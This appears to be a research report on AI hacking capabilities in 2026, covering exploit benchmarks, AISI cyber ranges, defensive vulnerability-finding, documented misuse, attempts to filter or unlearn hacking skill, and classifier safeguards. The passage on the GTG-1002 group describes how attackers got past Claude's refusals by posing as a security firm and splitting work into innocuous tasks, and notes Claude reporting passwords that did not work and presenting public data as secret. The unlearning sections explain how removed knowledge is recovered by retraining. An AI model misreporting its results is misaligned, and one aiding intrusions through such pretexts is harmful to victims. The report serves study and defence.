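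In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, reported results for the company's models, which the test's creators had checked. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and offered only to selected organisations, reached the top tier on 21 of the 41. No other model reached that tier with the same software around it, though one did so on two flaws with a proprietary set-up. In the spring of 2026, most models could therefore trigger flaws but not fully exploit them, even without a rule limiting them to that. By September, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

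Two other tests in the May report are broader. ExploitGym has 898 repaired flaws from a wide range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system. With two hours per task and some standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The other test, SCONE-bench, involves smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The testers chose 12 thefts that came to light after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised the published accounts. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 in simulation and took $35 million in pretend money.

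Anthropic was grading its own product in two of these three tests, and in ExploitBench and ExploitGym the testers told the model where the flaw was. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, gave a more mixed assessment. It rated Mythos Preview exceptional at reading source code but less effective at exploiting the flaws it found, according to Johnson (2026) in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*. XBOW tests largely against running web applications, which may explain part of the difference.

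A real intrusion involves more than one exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges, where a model must carry out an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But experts had planted the flaws in The Last Ones in a sequence that led to the goal, and AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting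 off alarms.

AISI removed some of those weaknesses in Zero Energy, a range whose results it published in December 2026. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build the network, and the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had three separately managed parts, protected administrator workstations, encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks. Nobody deliberately built in a route for an attacker. The model started on a machine with a network connection and no password, and had to recover the stored form of the password of the research department's chief administrator.

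GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only the objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools to reach it, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

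AISI attached many caveats to this result. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards. No human or AI team was watching for the attack. One of Windows' stronger protections was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. A mistake in the range's router also let the model appear to be inside the network from the start and skip the outer defences it was supposed to break through first. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But given the security he commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help.

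The security company Irregular tested the same two models on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. Both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones, so how difficult experts find challenges is at best a rough guide to which ones a model can solve.

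### Did AI systems break encryption?

Over the last weekend of November 2026, rumours spread that an American AI lab had cracked RSA-2048, an encryption method that protects bank accounts and much else. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard this from a few people. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on a different subject.

The papers concern lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. Two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that should be too hard even for future quantum computers, which could break older methods such as RSA if anyone built one large enough. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum method that solves very large versions of these problems faster than any earlier method. At the sizes the standards use, it is much slower than the attacks already known, which are themselves far too slow to work. Otto (2026) reported in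 *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers had calculated that a break would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. AI did not break either standard, but Anthropic said the work had made it somewhat less confident in their long-term security.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies' researchers, working independently, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These weaknesses are mathematical and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies said that the public was not under immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA, were unaffected. They did not name the affected cryptographic methods and are keeping their own methods secret.

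Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* reported that nobody had found a practical break of RSA, but it was about the rumours and the lattice papers, and the joint statement neither confirms nor rules out a weakness in RSA. According to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*, an Anthropic engineer used Claude in September to help break an 896-bit RSA key, which took ten days and thousands of powerful chips. The effort rises so steeply with key length that this result is weak evidence about the security of 2,048-bit keys.

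The reaction offers some indirect evidence. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 2 December the NSA told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. However, the White House's cyber office and two agencies, including the NSA, said that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems over several years but now mean to finish in the first half of 2027. This suggests that they take the advances seriously, since companies do not usually rush such expensive work.

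The old argument about disclosure is harder when the weakness is in an encryption method. Cryptographers come to trust a method because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it, so an AI system that looks for weaknesses is doing ordinary research. But a broken method can't be repaired with two lines of code, and every organisation has to replace it wherever it is used. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most valuable systems exchange keys and until 2035 to finish the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Replacing the method also doesn't protect messages that a spy recorded years ago. Because repair is so slow, encryption is more like biology than like the hospital's booking program. Anthropic follows the 90-day convention for software flaws that Claude finds, but its statement with OpenAI gives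 no date for publishing weaknesses in encryption methods.

### What defenders have found and fixed

The largest record of defensive use comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it and these organisations had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

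Outsiders can check few of these claims, because the details stay private until the flaws are patched. When the security company VulnCheck searched the public register of vulnerabilities early in the project, it found 40 entries credited to Anthropic's researchers and only one that named Glasswing.

In Anthropic's scans of open-source software, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws by May 2026 and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws but rated only 62.4% high or critical, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at judging their severity.

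By 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates from all the Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, across all severities, and confirmed 94.2%. That figure slightly overstates the programme's success because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) are unlikely to fix. It also covers only the reviewed findings. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to maintainers, it sent 3,225 without outside review, often because maintainers had asked for them early.

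Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or about 12%. On 22 May, they had patched 97 of 1,596, about 6%, according to dashboard text that Coopersmith (2026) shared with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The share doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At the pace of those five months, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the rest, even if no new reports arrived.

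The true position is probably a little better, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make without announcing them, and some of the unchecked reports will turn out to be mistaken. But several maintainers told the company in May that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to report more slowly. Delay is also risky. In one check of the ledger, VulnCheck found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them, which means that other people had found them too, and some of those people could have been thieves.

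Companies that repair their own code move much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to persuade overworked volunteers that the flaws were real. Similarly, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for faulty settings in AISI's own cloud systems, and fixed several real problems.

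### What attackers have done

Attackers do not disclose how they use AI, so most recorded misuse is what AI companies notice on their own services and choose to report.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped choose which files to steal and helped write the demands.

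Anthropic reported a more ambitious case in November 2025. A group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be backed by the Chinese state, had used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data, and that human operators stepped in for only a handful of decisions in each campaign. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

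The hackers had got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. They cut the job into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own, and most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing. GTG-1002's story, tools and requests therefore matched those of a legitimate tester. The only thing missing was a contract, which Claude had no means of checking. Anthropic caught the group by studying its pattern of use over about ten days. Claude also hindered the group by reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces that others would need to verify its account.

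Evidence of a wider wave of AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 is weak. Reuters surveyed 16 companies that respond to intrusions or insure against them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic reports theoretical weaknesses in two US crypto standards*, which relays a CNBC report. Some of the companies reported 30 to 100% more breaches in October than in the same month of 2025 or in other parts of 2026. But only some of the 16 saw a rise, they compared October with different periods, and breach counts don't measure how many attackers used AI. The figures would fit the spread of capable models among criminals, but they would also fit an ordinary bad month.

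### Who gains more, and for how long?

Schneier expects attackers to do better in the short term and defenders in the long term. He thinks finding and exploiting a flaw is easier than finding and fixing it, and many systems never receive patches. Eventually, though, programmers will use AI to search their code for flaws before releasing it, and a flaw that Mozilla has removed from Firefox is permanently gone.

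The open-source counts support the first half of this forecast. An attacker with the list of candidates could try one and move on if it failed. Maintainers have to confirm each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else, and then wait for users to install it. Defenders have the advantage of access to their own source code, but that advantage may be shrinking. Johnson reported that XBOW found GPT-5.5 without the code beat the older GPT-5 with it.

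The second half is less certain, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many in Firefox as Claude Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. Better ways of using the same models also find more. When Anthropic had a group of agents search 15 open-source projects, they found 21 flaws working separately and 266 when they shared information, which took about four times the computing. So even if this year's model finds no flaws in a program, next year's may find some. Schneier's long term arrives if programmers can remove old flaws faster than they write new ones, and faster than each new model finds flaws that the last one missed.

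Until then, defenders' best protection is to get the newest models first. In May 2026 Anthropic expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. AISI found that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to six months, and on that basis Haigh expects open models to gain abilities like Astra's during 2027. A lead of that length is enough for Mozilla, which repaired 271 flaws while still testing the model, but too short for the maintainers on Anthropic's list, who patched 532 in more than five months. It makes almost no difference to a hospital whose booking program no one maintains any more. Haigh advises replacing such internet-facing systems or taking them offline, and assuming in the meantime that someone may already have broken in.

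## Can a model be kept from learning how to hack?

Defenders would have more time to repair old systems if the models that anyone can use were poor at attacking them. A developer can leave hacking material out of the training data, train a finished model to lose its hacking knowledge, or direct that knowledge into particular weights during training and delete them later. Researchers have tested all three methods, but mostly on small models and mostly with biology as the forbidden subject. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Tencent filtered hacking material out of the training data for large commercial models, and Moonshot published a score for its model with and without the filtering.

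### Facts and skills

Hacking requires both facts and skill, and a developer would have to remove them from a model in different ways. One such fact is the maintenance password for a certain industrial controller, which is printed in its manual. Nobody can work out that password by reasoning, so a model that wasn't trained on it has to look it up. An example of skill is opening an unfamiliar program, noticing that it doesn't check the length of an incoming message, and working out what an overlong message will overwrite. This skill draws on arithmetic, reading code and patient debugging, and no single web page contains it.

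Facts and skill also require different tests. A multiple-choice exam mainly measures knowledge of facts, while ExploitBench, which requires a working exploit, mainly measures skill. A removal method could greatly lower a model's exam score while barely affecting its ability to write exploits. Much of the published research on removal reports exam results.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can't pay people to read trillions of words, and running a large language model over all of them would also be expensive. They therefore sort the text in stages, starting with the cheapest test. One of the most detailed public accounts is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, AISI and other institutions, who wanted to produce a model without knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons.

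The team began with a list of about 6,000 technical terms. A program searched every document for these terms and put any document with fewer than two of them into the training set. The remaining documents, about 8% of the total, went to a classifier, a small language model trained to recognise the dangerous material, and those it judged harmless were also added to the training set. A leaflet about vaccines, for example, might name two of the listed viruses and still pass. Because the classifier processed so few documents, the whole procedure added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The team also tried a simpler version without the classifier, which excluded every document containing two or more of the terms.

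O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text, and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text for comparison. The models trained on filtered text did little better than guessing on questions about dangerous biology. The team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

Next, the team tested whether someone who downloaded a filtered model could undo the filtering. They trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps, and the filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

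The attack still used little compute. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the longest run needed about 12 billion billion operations, or roughly a working day on one high-end AI chip. A government laboratory could use thousands of times as much compute, but it would also need far more text on the subject, which may be harder to get than the chips.

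The filter also had a more basic weakness. The filtered models could use the missing information when the team put it in the prompt, because they had kept the general ability to read a scientific text and draw conclusions from it.

In August 2025, Anthropic described a similar experiment that had a smaller effect, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. It removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. A model trained on the unfiltered data answered 33.7% of questions on these subjects correctly, and one trained on the filtered data answered 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

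### What carries over from biology to hacking?

A word list suits biology because the names of dangerous pathogens and laboratory techniques seldom appear in other writing, but hacking terms appear throughout ordinary software engineering. Programmers write about injections, payloads and overflows in routine work such as maintaining a shop's website. The history of almost any large program also includes hundreds of small repairs to memory errors, and each repair shows what the error was. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning about such flaws would also remove much of the text that teaches it to program well.

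Filtering documents also doesn't prevent a model from learning by practice. If some of the problems it solves later in training involve breaking into a practice machine, it can learn to hack even if it never read about hacking. The developer would have to search the practice problems too, and decide whether to remove exercises such as finding the cause of a crash.

The biology results probably apply best to obscure facts. For example, only a few documents describe the weaknesses of a particular controller in a water-treatment plant, they use specialised terms, and a model could hardly deduce their contents from general knowledge. A filter could plausibly keep such details out of a model without much harm to its programming ability. An attacker who wanted them would have to find the documents and paste them in, which would be difficult only if the documents were not on the web.

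### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model from scratch is very expensive. Unlearning starts from a finished model, so it is much cheaper. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that unlearning researchers commonly use. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has four-option multiple-choice questions: about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on hacking and 408 on chemistry. The hacking questions follow the stages of an attack, from studying the target and finding flaws to exploiting them and operating inside the system.

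The questions are a proxy. They test neighbouring knowledge because publishing a list of truly dangerous questions and answers would create the hazard they were meant to reduce. The assumption is that a model that cannot answer them will also lack the more dangerous details. This is plausible for biology, where each step depends on knowing earlier ones. It is less convincing for hacking, because a model may fail a question about the name of a technique and still reinvent the technique when a task requires it.

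Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method called RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU changes the weights in a few layers so that forbidden text produces useless activations while other text produces the same ones as before. The training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

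Loss = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α·‖h(y) − h₀(y)‖²

Here x is forbidden text and y is harmless text. The activations of the model in training are h, and those of the original model are h₀. The direction u is chosen at random before training, c sets how far along u the activations for forbidden text should move, and the vertical bars measure distance. The first term shrinks as those activations approach that target. The second shrinks as the activations for harmless text approach those of the original model, and α sets the weight of this term. After training, the model's later layers receive something close to noise whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

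Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the hacking questions. On MMLU, a general exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, it fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on MMLU's introductory computer security questions fell much further. Those questions cover elementary material that any system administrator needs, so the loss also made the model less useful to defenders.

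Zephyr-7B had little knowledge of hacking to begin with. Its score of 44.0% was less than twenty points above guessing, and a model that scored so low was never going to write a working exploit for a modern browser. Removing its knowledge is little evidence of whether the same procedure would remove that ability from a model that had it.

Researchers have been slow to move on from this set-up. *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) both test their methods on the WMDP questions with the same small model. *UnlearningSoup* also combines accuracy in biology and hacking into a single score. These exams can't show whether a method that works well on Zephyr-7B's answers would have any effect on the exploits written by a model like GPT-6 Astra.

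### Removed, or only hidden?

A model that stops answering questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge or may just no longer express it. Further training can distinguish between the two, because a model that still has the knowledge should recover it much faster than one that has to learn it again.

In 2024 two groups ran tests of this kind, and both found that much of the supposedly unlearned knowledge was still there. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues trained models treated with RMU on ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject, and most of the lost ability came back. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology or hacking, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. The researchers also recovered most of the ability without any training, by cancelling particular directions in the models' activations.

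In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had a model unlearn a set of facts, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the others. They chose facts that couldn't be guessed from one another, so the model could not learn the test answers from the retraining. It still recovered 88% of its original accuracy.

The loss function helps explain Łucki's result. RMU rewards a model for sending forbidden text to a meaningless point, and the easiest way to do that is to add a diversion. The formula doesn't require training to erase the facts themselves, which may be in layers that RMU never alters, so an attacker only has to remove the diversion to recover them.

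This is also why filtering resisted retraining so much better in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that never learned the facts has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to supply all of it. The difference matters less for a model that only its developer can run, because outsiders cannot retrain it freely. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so the difference may determine whether the removal lasts more than a few hours.

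### Making the removal last

Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They train a second model only on the outputs of a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning. The first model's hidden knowledge seldom shows in those outputs, so the second model has little opportunity to learn it.

Training a blank model from the beginning is expensive, so the team also tried a less expensive method. They damaged the unlearned model's weights with random noise, then repaired the damage by training the model on the outputs of the undamaged copy. More noise made the removal harder to reverse but took more computing to repair. In small tests on language and arithmetic, the repaired model resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60 to 80% as much computing. The method also improved resistance on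 the WMDP questions. But even 60% of the cost of training a leading model is a lot of money, and a developer willing to pay it might prefer to filter the data in the first place.

Something similar may have happened by accident to Kimi K3, the predecessor of Moonshot's filtered model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers, and Anthropic's classifiers had already blocked advanced attacks from those answers.

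In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Igor Shilov and colleagues built the removal into training. They reserved some of a model's weights for a forbidden subject, and only those weights changed when the training text was labelled as being about that subject. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero and kept the rest of the model. Mistakes in labelling did less harm than they would with a filter, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled forbidden text tends to change them too. Setting those weights to zero then also removes what the model learned from that text.

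The team tested this by removing knowledge of biology from a model trained on the English Wikipedia. An attacker needed seven times as many training steps to restore that knowledge as after RMU. The model had only 254 million weights, though, and an encyclopedia separates subjects more clearly than most text does.

Reserving weights for dual-use knowledge could let a developer produce two models from a single training run. Vetted penetration testers could get the complete model, and everyone else a public model with the reserved weights removed. But the developer would still have to decide which text belongs to the forbidden subject. An explanation of how programs store data in memory helps a model both to write reliable software and to attack badly written software. If that knowledge is stored in the reserved weights, removing them makes the public model worse at programming; otherwise,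 the public model keeps much of what it needs to hack.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best-documented attempt to remove hacking skill from a large commercial model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (October 2026) describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with a great deal of additional training, and Moonshot promises there to release the weights by 4 November. K3 had 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), about four hundred times as many as the models in the EleutherAI experiment.

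Moonshot found that hacking material had unintentionally ended up in two parts of its training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Some was in the text for mid-training, when developers train a model on selected material after it has processed the bulk of the web. The rest was in the practice problems for reinforcement learning, some of which were exercises in vulnerability research. The company removed the hacking material from both parts and kept the general programming material.

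Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The company's own test requires a model to find and exploit flaws in a controlled environment. The filtered version scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. AISI and its American counterpart have tested K3 itself, though, and NIST published the results.

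If the figures are right, the removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19.0%. An attacker might hardly notice, since they lose little from a failed attempt and have plenty of other targets. K3.1 Pro also still did better on the test than K3, so Moonshot made more hacking ability available by releasing it, though less than it might have.

Moonshot says it does not want to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. That commits the company only to staying behind the best existing model, and the best model keeps improving. A developer could follow this rule and still release a model in 2027 with hacking abilities that would have alarmed people in 2025.

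The removal also came late. K3.1 Pro inherited K3's weights, so it presumably retains whatever K3 learned from security blogs, manuals and published exploits during its first pass over the web. The resistance to retraining in *Deep Ignorance* came from filtering the data before the model learned anything, and there is little reason to expect as much from a filter applied halfway through. K3.1 Pro may have had less practice at using what it knows, but an attacker with the weights could provide that practice.

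Ordinary programming ability does not seem to have suffered much. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic command-line work, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. These are also the company's own figures. If they are accurate, they are good news for customers but rather worrying for anyone who hopes a model can be excellent at command-line work and still be poor at using a command line to break into systems.

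### Hy4

Tencent released its model Hy4 on 4 November and said it had restricted the security training to defensive work, such as finding software flaws and helping to fix them. Sunil and Baptista reported for Reuters, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, that the company left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing systems for weaknesses. A shorter version of the report in The Straits Times also lists reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) among the excluded topics.

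Tencent drew its line roughly between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The hospital's programmer, tester and thief all followed the same steps, and Hy4 should be able to help with as many of them as the programmer needs. The tester gets less help, as does an analyst who wants to know what a suspicious file on a ward computer does, since that is reverse engineering too. The thief gets help finding a flaw but needs another tool or model for the rest.

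It is hard to tell whether Hy4 really stops there. Tencent's own security specialists tested the model and saw no evidence of increased danger from people using it to attack software or get past protections. The announcement, as Sunil and Baptista reported it, gives no score and does not say which model or standard the specialists compared it with. Tencent promised to release a report on its safety testing later, along with the weights.

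Tencent had also already published the 770 billion weights of an early version, Hy4 preview. Its model card says that Tencent built training data around the work of its in-house experts, including security experts, and mentions no limit on hacking material. If the final model turns out to be noticeably worse at attacking, someone who wants that ability can try the preview instead.

Other developers have made similar announcements. In a news report on the Chinese models that November, Ding and Anderson wrote that Alibaba's recent models also had weaker offensive abilities, and that the company had kept the weights of its latest flagship model private. They linked the changes to the government's draft rules on exporting hacking technology. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material offered a good balance between cost and effectiveness,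 "but it's not perfect".

### Does hacking skill come from ordinary programming?

The most serious objection to all of these methods is that a model can become good at hacking without studying it. Exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding a program better than its author did, and developers spend billions of dollars teaching models to understand programs. On this view, a model could still hack even if a filter had removed the vocabulary of hacking from its training data.

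Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the objection. The company says it did not train the model specifically to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. But this does not rule out hacking material in the training data. Moonshot found hacking exercises in its practice problems even though it had not set out to include them. The public web also contains many exploits, so a model trained on most of it will have been trained on them too, whatever its developer intended.

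Moonshot's comparison is a better test because the two versions differed only in whether hacking material was removed from the later stages of training. If most of the skill had come from that material, removing it should have lowered the score a great deal, but the score fell by only about a tenth. The other nine-tenths must have come from general programming ability, from what K3 had already learned, or from hacking material that the filter missed, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Finding out would require training a model of that size from the beginning without any security text, which would be expensive.

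K3.1 Pro's lead over K3 also supports the objection. Moonshot announced the removal only with K3.1 Pro, so K3 was presumably trained on the kind of material that was removed. General improvement in the newer model apparently more than made up for the loss.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible by training it to solve capture-the-flag hacking challenges. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level. Both models were much weaker than today's, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that the release was safe, but the finding is consistent with Moonshot's. A model's hacking ability seems to depend mostly on its general ability, though specialised training can raise or lower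 it.

Some evidence suggests that a model can program well without being good at hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 was a strong programmer in the spring of 2026, yet it succeeded on ExploitGym only about a tenth as often as Mythos Preview. Removing material that helps a model learn to hack might keep its hacking ability low. But by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview reached its level without any special help, and each new model starts closer to that level.

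Filtering therefore seems to delay hacking skill more than prevent it. Moonshot's filtering lowered its model's score on one test by 9.5 points. If general training adds that many points in a few months, a developer that relies on filtering alone delays the skill by only those few months. Each further delay would require stricter filtering, which would eventually remove ordinary programming material.

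### Putting the knowledge back

An attacker can give a model the hacking knowledge left out of its training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and a hacking agent can look up such information itself. The GTG-1002 group relied mostly on open-source penetration-testing programs, which come with manuals. A model trained without any information about such a program could read the manual and run it.

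The software around a model can supply skill as well as facts. Tencent's security laboratory, Xuanwu, built a system called Atuin in which several agents work together to find and reproduce vulnerabilities. The laboratory tested it on CyberGym, a collection of known flaws that a model must trigger from a description. With GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%), according to Tencent (2026). Zhipu AI had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool. The laboratory attributes the 15.3-point difference to Atuin's design, security-specific instructions and control of the workflow.

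Those 15.3 points can't be compared directly with the 9.5 that Moonshot removed, because the tests are different and each company measured its own product. Separate teams also ran the two CyberGym tests, perhaps with different budgets. Still, Tencent may have added more hacking ability to a model without changing its weights than Moonshot removed by changing its model's training. Tencent also limited Hy4, but nothing prevents someone from putting Hy4 inside a system like Atuin.

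In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and that filtering and similar protections fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model or develops offensive skill independently. They write that defenders have so far relied on skilled labour being scarce, which led attackers to save tailored attacks for valuable targets. AI agents remove that protection because they can try thousands of targets and profit from a few successes. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues therefore want defenders to build offensive skill of their own, which a model that had never learned to hack could not provide.

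This argument is stronger against the claim that filtering is a complete defence than against the claim that it hinders some attackers, since not every attacker can build a system like Atuin or retrain a model with trillions of weights. A teenager who downloads a model and asks it for an exploit may give up when the exploit fails. But if one more capable person publishes a retrained copy or a good set of tools, the teenager can use those instead, and the filter no longer protects anyone from him.

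How long a filter delays misuse therefore depends on how quickly that more capable person can work, and outsiders could measure this once they have a filtered model's weights. They could train K3.1 Pro on ordinary capture-the-flag exercises and record how long its score takes to rise from 81.0% to 90.5%, much as OpenAI tried to bring out the most dangerous capabilities of gpt-oss. If this takes several months on thousands of chips, Moonshot's filter is a real obstacle, but if it takes a weekend, the filter has mostly just lowered the score Moonshot announced.

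## How are requests for hacking help blocked, and what does blocking cost defenders?

Filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its hacking skill. A developer that keeps a model's weights private can also control which requests the model answers. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with two layers, the model's trained refusals and a set of classifiers. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the model, as Anthropic did for one of its models in under three weeks in June 2026.

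OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the company trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and uses classifiers to detect less obvious signs of misuse. Its example of an ambiguous request is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step towards a patch or a break-in.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic has published the most detail on how to build a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, the model could explain school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

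A language model without refusal training then wrote questions for every category on the list, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples, as people do to get past safeguards, and had a model invent more attacks. They added many harmless questions and trained two classifiers on the whole collection, one to judge prompts and one to judge answers. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

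Users see an answer appear a word at a time, so the second classifier has to check it before it is complete. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get ten forbidden questions answered. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more legitimate requests than later versions. One later version stopped over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model's trained refusals alone. It raised the share of refused requests on Claude's website by 0.38 percentage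 points and added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Some harmful answers look innocent without the question, so the new system judges the two together. It also saves the expensive check for suspicious cases. A cheap probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and passes about one in eighteen to a separate language model. The system then combines the two scores:

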